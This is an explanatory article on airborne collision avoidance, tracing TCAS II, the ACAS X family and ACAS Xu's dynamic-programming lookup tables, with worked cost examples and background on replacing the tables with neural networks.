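# ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu: collision avoidance tables for drones and the attempt to replace them with neural networks

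## Aircraft collision avoidance, decision tables and neural networks

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, issues an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Large airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s. The newest family of them, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), finds the best manoeuvre by looking it up in a large table of numbers computed in advance. Within this family, ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft and ACAS sXu is for small ones. In 2016 researchers proposed replacing the ACAS Xu table with a set of small neural networks. These networks became the most used test case for methods that prove mathematical statements about neural networks.

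### The last layer of protection

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart, of which collision avoidance is the last. The first is planning, which assigns, for example, odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even altitudes to westbound ones. The second operates during the flight, when air traffic controllers give instructions that keep aircraft apart or, in less structured airspace, pilots watch for other aircraft by eye and keep their distance. The collision avoidance system acts when both of these layers have failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. By convention, the aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship and the other aircraft is called the intruder.

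EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the system as a last-resort safety net that works independently of air traffic control and of the aircraft's own navigation equipment. It is independent of the controller because a controller's mistake may have brought the two aircraft together. For the same reason, pilots follow the system's instruction when it conflicts with the controller's.

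Staying "well clear" requires more separation than avoiding a collision and is less urgent. A pilot on board judges this separation by eye, but a remote pilot cannot, so standards for uncrewed aircraft define it numerically. In *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, Rorie and Smith give the thresholds for en-route traffic as 4,000 ft horizontally, 450 ft vertically and roughly 35 seconds to the closest point of approach. An alert at that range leaves the remote pilot time to choose a manoeuvre and, on an instrument flight, to agree it with the controller.

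Safety studies count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which occur when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. Analysts prefer NMACs to actual collisions because they can detect them in a simulation that treats each aircraft as a point, without modeling wings and tails. NMAC counts overstate the danger by design, and Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a real collision. The dimensions are based on the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

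### TCAS II and its hand-written rules

Most airliners today use TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began work on TCAS after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978. Congress made TCAS II compulsory for many aircraft after a similar collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry it.

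TCAS II finds other aircraft by sending radio interrogations to their transponders, the devices that reply with identity and altitude. An aircraft without a working transponder is invisible to it. When the equipment detects a possible threat it first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the intruder. If the danger grows it issues a resolution advisory, which gives the vertical speed to fly. (From here on, "advisory" on its own means an instruction of this second kind, or the output "clear of conflict", COC, when no manoeuvre is necessary.)

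Engineers wrote the rules behind these advisories by hand. The software projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at constant speed and alerts if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below set thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. In that direction, it picks the gentlest advisory that gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the better direction is down. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 ft/min, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 ft/min or descend at 2,500 ft/min. Stopping the climb gives less than 400 ft and descending at 1,500 ft/min is enough, so the software advises descending at 1,500 ft/min. If the intruder also has TCAS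 II, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up while the other goes down.

In simulation studies, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews comply. It can fail when someone behaves in a way its rules do not cover. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller who did not know that TCAS had issued an alert told a Tupolev 154 to descend while its TCAS called for a climb. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, a Boeing 757 followed its own TCAS advisory to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. Version 7.0, then in use, could reverse an advisory that was going wrong, but its rules failed to trigger the reversal when two aircraft climbed or descended together, within 100 ft of each other vertically. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years.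 Version 7.1 fixed this and became compulsory in Europe in December 2015.

Such delays arise partly because changing one rule can alter alert rates and collision risk in seemingly unrelated encounters, so even a small amendment needs a long analysis. TCAS II also alerts too often in crowded airspace, where aircraft pass closely but safely, and the same interactions between rules have made this hard to fix.

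### Why drones needed something else

TCAS II is poorly suited to uncrewed aircraft. European Union rules (2025) require TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, but exempt uncrewed aircraft.

One obstacle is that an aircraft must be able to climb at 2,500 ft/min to follow TCAS II advisories, and many drones cannot. An aircraft that climbs slowly can often still turn, but TCAS II never advises a turn. Its designers left turns out because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and because an antenna on the aircraft measures the direction of a transponder's reply too crudely to base a turn on it. The second reason is weaker now that many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B, which gives a receiver a far more accurate horizontal position for them.

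The other obstacle is detecting other aircraft. A pilot on board can see a glider that has no transponder, but a remote pilot depends on sensors such as ADS-B receivers, transponder interrogators, airborne radar, cameras or ground radar. The sensors and the quality of their data vary from drone to drone. Weight and electrical power are also limited. According to the FAA's *Integration of ACAS-X into Sense and Avoid for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the first detect-and-avoid standard for drones set the same transponder-interrogation requirements as the TCAS standard, which was meant for large transport aircraft.

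### The ACAS X family

The FAA has paid for research on ACAS X since 2009. The members share one method, and engineers tune each to a class of aircraft or a type of operation:

- ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS II for large crewed aircraft, with the same set of vertical advisories.
- ACAS Xo is an optional addition to Xa for special procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where Xa alone might alert needlessly.
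- ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft, accepts data from many kinds of sensor and adds horizontal advisories to gentler vertical ones.
- ACAS sXu extends Xu to small uncrewed aircraft, with a wingspan below 50 ft.
- ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, with or without a pilot on board.

ACAS Xr was developed because related systems suit rotorcraft poorly. TCAS II has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which Rorie (2023) describes as minor for an aeroplane but a severe limitation for a helicopter, and ACAS Xu assumes a fixed-wing aircraft. Xr is also the only member of the ACAS X family without a finished standard. EUROCAE (2026), the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, opened a draft for comment until May 2026, and the FAA (2026) still listed the American version as in work in June. A published standard does not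 by itself put a system into service. The ACAS Xu standard dates from December 2020, but the same FAA list gives June 2028 as the expected date for the agency's guidance on it.

### A lookup table

ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with a lookup table. The table lists a large number of possible situations, called states, and for each state it holds one score per advisory. The equipment finds the present state and issues the advisory with the best score. Here is an invented miniature with four states and three advisories, in which a higher score is better:

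| Intruder | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 ft away, ahead to the left | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| 12,000 ft away, ahead to the right | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| 4,000 ft away, ahead to the left | 40 | 20 | 75 |
| 4,000 ft away, ahead to the right | 40 | 75 | 20 |

With the intruder far off, clear of conflict wins. With the intruder close on the left, a weak right turn wins. Between entries the equipment interpolates, that is, it takes a weighted average of the neighbours. An intruder 8,000 ft away on the left is halfway between two rows, so clear of conflict scores 67.5 and weak right scores 81.5, and the advisory is to turn right. (Some versions store costs in place of scores, and then the lowest number wins.)

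In the real system, an optimisation method called dynamic programming computes the scores by weighing the danger of a collision against the nuisance of an alert. The rules for using the table stay simple, so manufacturers no longer have to translate a complicated set of if-then rules into code, and updating the logic means replacing the table.

The method needs a lot of memory. The horizontal logic describes a state by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. With only ten values for each of the six numerical quantities and five possible previous advisories, there would be five million states. Scoring five advisories in each state would take 25 million numbers. Ten values is a coarse grid for a quantity like distance, and doubling the number of values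 for all six quantities would multiply the total by 64.

### A ReLU network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by adjusting the weights until its outputs for a set of examples are close to the right answers. A network trained on the entries of a lookup table is a compact formula that approximates the table.

The networks in the ACAS Xu work are ReLU ("rectified linear unit") networks. Each hidden unit, a calculating step between input and output, computes a weighted sum *x* of the numbers it receives and outputs max(0, *x*), which is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. A network with two such units can compute the vertical distance between two aircraft, whichever is higher. Let *d* be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, in hundreds of feet. One unit outputs max(0, *d*), the other outputs max(0, −*d*), and the network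 adds the two. If the intruder is 300 ft above, the units output 3 and 0, and the network outputs 3. If it is 300 ft below, they output 0 and 3, and the network again outputs 3.

The graph of the output is two straight lines that meet at *d* = 0. Every ReLU network is also linear in pieces, because each unit is either off or passes its sum through unchanged. For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The difficulty is that thirty units allow up to about a billion patterns, and each further unit doubles that limit.

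### Testing and proof

The output of the two-unit network is exactly zero at *d* = 0, so the claim that it is always greater than zero is false. The input *d* = 0 is a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the claim. A tester who tried a million random altitude differences would almost certainly miss it. The weaker claim that the output is never negative is true, because neither unit can output a negative number and the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. This argument proves the claim for every possible input without testing any of them.

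Engineers need both simulation and proof as evidence for collision avoidance. To estimate how often an NMAC happens, they simulate large numbers of encounters drawn from a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other. NMACs are rare, however, and if the probability is one in a billion per encounter, plain random sampling needs billions of runs for a reliable figure. Proof suits other kinds of question. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. A proof of this covers every speed and distance in the region, including combinations that no tester would have thought of. It does not show that the aircraft, once it climbs, misses the intruder, which is harder to establish.

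### Certification and the puzzle

Certifying avionics software means convincing an aviation authority, such as the FAA or its European counterpart EASA, that the equipment meets a published standard and works safely in the aircraft that will carry it. For collision avoidance, the process starts with an industry standard, continues with the authority's instructions to manufacturers, and ends with approval to install the equipment on a specific type of aircraft.

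An engineer can look up any entry in the ACAS Xu table and see which advisory it gives, but the table is too big for the memory of older avionics. A neural network that imitates the table would fit easily and might replace it. However, people can't interpret the network's weights, and its agreement with the table at a million points doesn't guarantee that the two will agree at another.

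## How ACAS X computes its decision table

Engineers model how aircraft move and set a penalty for each bad outcome, and a computer uses these to calculate the scores in an ACAS X table. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) describe the method for an early prototype that issues climb and descend advisories. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which pioneered this approach for the FAA. Their table holds costs, which are scores with the sign reversed, so the system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost.

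### States, actions and chance

The method treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. Each second, the system picks an action *a* based on the current state *s*, and the next state is *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any relevant information about the past.

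The prototype's state has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest horizontally, and an advisory variable. The model assumes that a pilot reacts five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The advisory variable therefore records which advisory is on display and how many seconds remain before the pilot acts on it, and it has 23 possible values. The grid for the other four variables has 21 values for the height difference (every 100 ft from 1,000 ft below to 1,000 ft above), 21 for each vertical speed and 41 for the time. Combined with the 23 advisory values, that makes about 8.7 million states.

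The first advisory can be a climb or descent at 1,500 ft/min. The system can then strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, weaken it again, reverse its direction or end it.

The motion model is deliberately simple. In its first version, the aircraft fly straight at each other at a constant closing speed, and only their vertical motion is uncertain. Each second, an aircraft whose pilot is not following an advisory gets a random vertical acceleration, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3 ft/s². An aircraft whose pilot is following an advisory accelerates at exactly a quarter of *g*, or a third of *g* for later advisories, until it reaches the required vertical rate.

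A computer cannot sum over every point of a bell curve, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replace the curve with five cases. In one, with probability 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four, with probability 1/6 each, one aircraft accelerates up or down and the other does not. Each case leads to an exact height and speed, which usually fall between grid points, so the program divides the case's probability among the surrounding grid points and gives more to the nearer ones. For example, if the height difference is 130 ft, the grid point at 100 ft gets 70% and the one at 200 ft gets 30%, which keeps the average at 130 ft.

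### What each outcome costs

The prototype assigns a penalty of 1 to an NMAC, 0.01 to a first alert or a reversal, and 0.009 to a strengthening, because a strengthening is a milder manoeuvre than a reversal. It also assigns a reward of 0.0001 to each second without an alert, which discourages advisories from continuing after the danger is over.

Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Ignoring the smaller values, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Without a penalty for alerts, the system would issue one at the slightest risk, and pilots stop complying with alerts when they get too many. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose the values somewhat arbitrarily.

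### Working backwards from the collision

The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost. The model has more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), so the computer cannot try them all. Instead, it uses dynamic programming, which works backward from the end and avoids listing the paths.

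At the moment of closest approach there is nothing left to decide. The cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average of the final costs, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each. The cost of the state is the lowest of these. The computer repeats the step for two seconds out, then three, and so on up to 40. The formula for this step is the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

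*J*ₖ(*s*) = minₐ [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* seconds left, *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in square brackets is the expected cost of taking action *a* now and the best actions afterwards. The table stores this cost for every state and every available action. For the prototype, the computation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a table of 263 MB.

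### A worked example

The following invented case is small enough to work out by hand. Let *h* be the ownship's height minus the intruder's, in whole units. A collision, which costs 1, occurs if *h* = 0 when the time runs out. Without an alert, *h* changes by −1, 0 or +1 each second with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Climbing costs 0.05 a second and raises *h* by 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise *h* stays the same. Descending is the mirror image. (The prototype charges for an alert once, when it begins. Charging by the second keeps the sums shorter.)

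With one second left and *h* = 0, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time, so its expected cost is 0.50. Climbing leads to a collision a quarter of the time, and its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, the lowest at *h* = 0. The same method gives a lowest expected cost of 0.05 at *h* = 1, where climbing is best, and 0 at *h* = 2, where no alert is necessary.

These three numbers are all it takes to go back another second. With two seconds left and *h* = 0, the costs are:

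- no alert: 1/4 × 0.05 + 1/2 × 0.30 + 1/4 × 0.05 = 0.175
- climb: 0.05 + 3/4 × 0.05 + 1/4 × 0.30 = 0.1625

The full table for both seconds is:

| Seconds left | *h* | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.30** | **0.30** |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | **0.05** | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | **0** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.175 | **0.1625** | **0.1625** |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | **0.0625** | 0.2875 |
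| 2 | 2 | **0.0125** | 0.05 | 0.0875 |

Climbing and descending tie at *h* = 0, and a fixed order of preference settles which one the system issues.

With two seconds left at *h* = 0, the expected cost of climbing is only 0.0125 lower than that of doing nothing, on a scale where a collision has a cost of 1. The differences can be even smaller in a realistic table. In one simulated encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, no advisory 0.013 and climbing 0.020. An error of only 0.001 in an approximation of that table could change the advisory.

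A small change in the costs can also change the advisory. Suppose climbing and descending cost 0.07 a second instead of 0.05. At *h* = 0 with two seconds left, climbing now costs 0.2025 and doing nothing costs 0.195, so it is better to wait. At *h* = 1, climbing still costs less than doing nothing, 0.0875 compared with 0.115. Waiting is better when the aircraft are level because the right direction may become clear in the next second, whereas it is already clear when they are one unit apart.

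When both aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same height, the prototype's table also delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. TCAS II does not do this, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The table never starts an alert in the last five seconds, because the pilot in the model takes exactly five seconds to react and a later alert would achieve nothing. This is a flaw in the model, since real pilots sometimes react faster. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos later gave the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second after a first advisory, which makes the average delay five seconds but allows for quicker reactions.

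### Adding the horizontal plane

Most encounters are not exactly head-on, but adding the horizontal geometry to the same grid would have produced a table of more than 1 TB. Because climbing or descending does not change how the aircraft move horizontally, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos could compute two smaller tables instead.

One table gives the cost of each vertical action for each possible number of seconds until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. The other covers about 730,000 horizontal situations and gives, for each, the probability that the aircraft will come that close in one second, two seconds and so on. In flight, the system averages the costs in the first table, weighted by the probabilities in the second. Together the tables take about 500 MB.

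The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu swaps the roles of the horizontal and vertical directions. Its grid covers the horizontal geometry, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation represents the vertical motion.

### Encounter models

The motion model has to be simple to keep the grid small. Engineers then test the finished table in simulations, which can use a more detailed model because they follow one encounter at a time. This second model, called an encounter model, generates realistic close encounters between aircraft.

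Lincoln Laboratory developed most of the encounter models in use in the United States. Nearly all of them are Bayesian networks fitted to radar or other tracking data, according to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, which accompanies a public collection of the models. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others. A simple one might first sample a class of airspace, then a type of aircraft typical of that airspace, then a speed typical of both. Fitting the network mostly means counting, for example, how often light aircraft in a given class of airspace fly at a given speed. The network can then generate millions of new encounters with similar statistics.

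The network that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used sets up the start of each encounter. It is based on nine months of US radar data and has sixteen variables, including airspace class, aircraft category, initial airspeed and acceleration. A companion network then changes each aircraft's turn rate and vertical speed from second to second. The model is "correlated", meaning that the two aircraft's movements may depend on each other, for example because a controller is directing them. *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers aircraft that fly by visual rules and may not be in contact with a controller. Drones are particularly likely to meet such aircraft.

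### Changing the costs after simulation

To choose a penalty for alerts, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried values from 0 to 1, computed a table for each, and plotted each table's safety against its alert rate. Engineers can use such a plot to find the penalty that gives the fewest alerts at a required level of safety.

The choice of costs makes a large difference. One version of the prototype guards against errors in the motion model by computing each action's cost under several motion models and using the highest. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested it on deliberately dangerous encounters from the correlated model. When they raised the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of encounters with an alert fell from 96% to 83%, but the share ending in an NMAC rose from 0.03% to 0.29%. With TCAS, 93% of encounters had an alert and 1.13% ended in an NMAC.

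The same backward computation can also find the states where a table performs poorly. With the policy fixed, it gives the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Simulating them at one minute per state would take 17 years. However, the faster method works only with a motion model that fits on the grid, so it cannot replace tests on the encounter model.

When the ACAS X programme tuned its own table, it used four sources of test encounters, which Kochenderfer and colleagues list in their 2012 article:

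- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted
- encounter models
- simulations of specific procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways
- stress tests with rare and difficult encounters

A team of experts compared the results with those of TCAS and decided what to correct first. Engineers then modified the logic and reran the simulations. After six such runs, the logic had a simulated collision risk 47% lower than that of TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

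Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the model and costs it is given, which may not be the best policy for real traffic. Inaccurate numbers in the model seem to do limited harm. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a table for one level of random vertical acceleration and tested it at levels from zero to almost twice as high. The table became less safe when the level was higher than assumed, but it outperformed TCAS at every level tested.

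Leaving something out of the model altogether is worse. On parallel runway approaches, the tuned ACAS X table issued 10,363 advisories and TCAS issued 7,580. The engineers had not included these approaches in the motion model, so the table did not allow for aircraft that fly close together on purpose. Similarly, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer if the computation assumes one fixed pilot response and pilots respond differently. Tuning helps only with faults that appear in at least one test encounter.

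### From sensor readings to an advisory

The calculation so far assumes that the state is known exactly, but sensors in flight are noisy, and bearing is the noisiest measurement. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos model a TCAS-type sensor with a typical bearing error of 10°, which shifts the measured position of an intruder 12,000 ft away by about 2,100 ft sideways.

An MDP in which the system has only noisy measurements of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In place of a single state, the system keeps a belief *b*, which gives each state *s* a probability *b*(*s*). After an action *a* and a new measurement *o*, it updates the belief:

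*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*s*′, *o*) Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts where the aircraft have moved since the last measurement. *O*(*s*′, *o*) is the probability of measuring *o* in state *s*′, so states that fit the new measurement become more probable. The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Computing the best action for every possible belief is infeasible, so ACAS X uses an approximation. It represents the belief by a small set of sample states, each with a weight. The samples come from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. For each advisory, the system looks up the score *Q*(*s*, *a*) at every sample and computes the weighted sum

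Σ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*)

ACAS Xu then issues the advisory with the highest sum. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) give this rule in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The rule accounts for present uncertainty but assumes there will be none from the next second on. It therefore works badly when some actions are worth taking for the information they provide, but this is not the case in collision avoidance, because the choice of advisory does little to improve the measurements.

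The worked example shows why the system needs the scores and not just the best advisory for each state. Suppose that, two seconds out, the ownship is one unit above the intruder with probability 0.6 and one unit below with probability 0.4. The best advisory is to climb in the first state and to descend in the second. The averages, in costs, are:

- climb: 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.2875 = 0.1525
- descend: 0.6 × 0.2875 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.1975
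- no alert: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10

Waiting is the best choice on average, although it is not the best in either state. A system that considered only the most likely state would climb, and so would one that took a weighted vote among each state's best advisory. TCAS II works from single best estimates, as Katz and colleagues note, and relies on extra rules to deal with uncertainty. Storing only the best advisory for each state would save a lot of memory, but the system could no longer compute these averages.

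### Online costs

The table leaves out some things that matter in flight, such as the ground. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest adding height above ground to the state and penalising descents at low altitude, but another variable would make the table much larger. Alternatively, the system can add an online cost to an advisory's cost from the table during flight, before it compares the advisories. A very high online cost for descending near the ground rules out a descent without changing the table.

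Online costs can also keep two aircraft from making the same manoeuvre. If the intruder has announced that it will climb, a very high cost on climbing makes the ownship choose the best of the remaining advisories. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos noted that the table's costs become inaccurate when such a restriction lasts, because they were computed as if every advisory would remain available. They expected the effect on performance to be small.

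### Several intruders

The table covers only one intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that including a second would take at least a hundred times as much memory and computing time. When there are several intruders, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately and combines them. The simplest alternative, following the advisory for the closest intruder, can send the ownship down into another aircraft below it.

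Adding the costs for each intruder can lead the system to choose the wrong action. In the worked example, suppose that intruder A is level with the ownship and intruder B is two units below it, both two seconds away. For A alone, climbing costs 0.1625 and no alert costs 0.175, so the ownship should climb. For B alone, climbing costs 0.05 and no alert costs 0.0125. The totals are 0.2125 for climbing and 0.1875 for no alert, so the system waits. B is hardly a threat, but it prevents the climb that the system would choose for A alone, because the sum counts the cost of the same alert twice.

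Another rule takes the highest cost for each advisory across the intruders. The result is 0.1625 for climbing and 0.175 for no alert, so the system does alert. But the result for descending is also 0.1625, even though descending takes the ownship towards B, because the rule counts only the intruder with the highest cost for each advisory. Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed a compromise that adds up the collision part of the costs across the intruders but counts only the largest alert part.

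In simulated encounters with two intruders, adding the costs led to fewer alerts but more NMACs than taking the highest cost. Both rules led to fewer NMACs than TCAS. Julian and colleagues describe both as options for ACAS Xu. Both rules use the cost of every advisory against every intruder, so a neural network that replaces the table has to reproduce both those costs and the best advisory.

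## ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft

US flight rules rely on a pilot on board to see and avoid other traffic. Because uncrewed aircraft have no such pilot, some operators fly them under a waiver, with a chase plane or observers on the ground, and others keep them in airspace reserved for them. ACAS Xu uses sensors to detect traffic and tables computed by dynamic programming to select an avoidance manoeuvre.

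RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147 Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) describes ACAS Xu as a system for aircraft that carry a transponder and an ADS-B transmitter, fly in controlled airspace and receive air traffic control services. (RTCA is the American counterpart of EUROCAE.) In sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386*, the avionics maker Sagetech expected the users of ACAS Xu to be uncrewed aircraft that weigh more than 55 lb (25 kg) and fly above 400 ft.

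### Staying well clear and avoiding collision

An uncrewed aircraft's detect-and-avoid system helps the remote pilot stay well clear of other traffic, and may also help avoid a collision if that fails. Sadler (2019) distinguishes three classes of equipment in *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*. Class 1 only helps the pilot stay well clear, Class 2 adds TCAS II, and Class 3 does both jobs with ACAS Xu. NASA researchers quoted by sUAS News expected that using a single logic for both jobs would remove many of the compatibility problems of the earlier classes.

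The well-clear function normally has three levels of alert: preventive, corrective and warning. Its guidance is suggestive, meaning the display shows a range of suitable manoeuvres and the pilot chooses one. Collision avoidance guidance is directive and gives a specific manoeuvre. Under EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), ACAS Xu merges the warning alert with the directive guidance, so the pilot goes straight from a corrective alert to a resolution advisory. Sadler notes that ACAS Xu also omits the usual guidance for getting well clear again after losing separation.

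The 2020 standard covers only en-route flight. It has no guidance for the terminal area (the busy airspace around an airport), and its default setting stops resolution advisories below 1,000 ft.

### The horizontal logic

ACAS Xu has separate tables for turns and for climbs and descents. The table for turns, which researchers later copied into neural networks, describes an encounter with seven variables. The last column below gives the number of grid values for each variable in the version used in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

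| Symbol | Variable | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Range: distance from the ownship to the intruder | 41 |
| θ | Bearing: direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| ψ | Relative heading: the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | 39 |
| *v*ₒwₙ | Speed of the ownship | 12 |
| *v*ᵢₙₜ | Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | 10 |
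| *a*ₚᵣₑᵥ | Previous advisory | 5 |

The two angles are easy to confuse. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, θ is 0° and ψ is 180°. If it is straight ahead and flying in the same direction as the ownship, both angles are 0°, and whether the ownship is catching up depends on the two speeds.

The variable τ is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Suppose vertical separation ends at 100 ft, as in the definition of an NMAC. If the intruder is 600 ft higher and the gap is closing at 1,000 ft/min, τ is 30 seconds. If the aircraft are already within 100 ft vertically, τ is zero. A turn is much less urgent at τ = 60 seconds than at τ = 0, even if the two encounters look identical from above.

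The system can issue five advisories:

- clear of conflict (COC)
- weak left, a turn at 1.5° per second
- weak right, also at 1.5° per second
- strong left, a turn at 3° per second
- strong right, also at 3° per second

At 200 knots, a strong turn follows a circle with a radius of about 6,400 ft, and a weak turn follows one twice as large. After 15 seconds, the strong turn moves the aircraft about 1,900 ft to the side of its original course, and the weak turn about 1,000 ft. These figures ignore the time it takes to roll into the turn. Both distances exceed the 500 ft that defines an NMAC, but the intruder is also moving and may turn the same way.

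The previous advisory is part of the state because the penalty for an advisory depends on the one before it. For example, reversing a left turn carries a higher penalty than continuing it.

### The vertical logic

The vertical table uses much the same five variables as the early climb-and-descend prototype. Katz and colleagues report that it has fewer advisories and lower target rates than the airliner version, and that the turns make up for the weaker climbs and descents. The system can issue a vertical advisory, a horizontal one or both at once. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* calls the combination "blended".

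Splitting the logic in two keeps the tables small, but each table treats motion in the other dimension as outside the system's control. In practice, a turn can affect a climb. Suppose a drone is climbing slowly near its maximum altitude and an airliner above it is descending. The airliner's crew gets a TCAS advisory to keep descending and pass below the drone. If the drone's horizontal logic then issues a turn advisory, the drone may be unable to turn without losing height. Both aircraft would then be descending, and the TCAS advisory might no longer separate them.

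### Finding the other aircraft

ACAS Xu accepts data on cooperative aircraft, which report their altitude or position by transponder or ADS-B, and on non-cooperative aircraft, which its own sensors have to find. Its tracking module runs a Kalman filter on the data from each source, so one intruder may produce several tracks. The module matches tracks of the same aircraft by identity code, or by how close together they are if there is no code. For each intruder, it then passes on the track from the best source.

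A faulty or malicious ADS-B transmitter can broadcast a false position. Under the standard, ACAS Xu may issue a resolution advisory based on ADS-B data only after checking the data by transponder interrogation or air-to-air radar. Occasional checks take far fewer interrogations than tracking an aircraft by transponder alone, which helps keep the radio channel free for air traffic control. The standard leaves protection against other attacks, such as false aircraft that use duplicate addresses, to the manufacturer.

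### Coordination with other aircraft

When both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one leads and the other follows. According to Katz and colleagues, in both ACAS X and TCAS II the aircraft with the lower transponder address leads. The leader chooses its advisory first, then sends the follower a restriction, such as "do not climb". A follower with ACAS X applies the restriction through online costs. TCAS II has no turn advisories, so only the vertical restrictions matter when a drone with ACAS Xu meets an airliner with TCAS II.

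For vertical manoeuvres, the restriction is simple to choose because one aircraft should go up and the other down. Turns are more complicated. The aircraft should turn in opposite directions if one is overtaking the other, but in the same direction if they meet head-on, for example both to their own right. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear.

ACAS Xu therefore has a separate table for horizontal coordination. Its designers computed this table from another MDP, in which the actions are the possible messages and not the turns. The leader looks up its own advisory in the main table, then the message to send in the coordination table.

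### How large the table is

Published figures for the size of the horizontal table differ widely because they refer to different versions. Most later work repeats the figures from *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which Julian, Lopez and colleagues wrote in 2016, two years after a test flight of ACAS Xu on NASA's Ikhana drone. At that time, dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly, with only a minor effect on the table's decisions.
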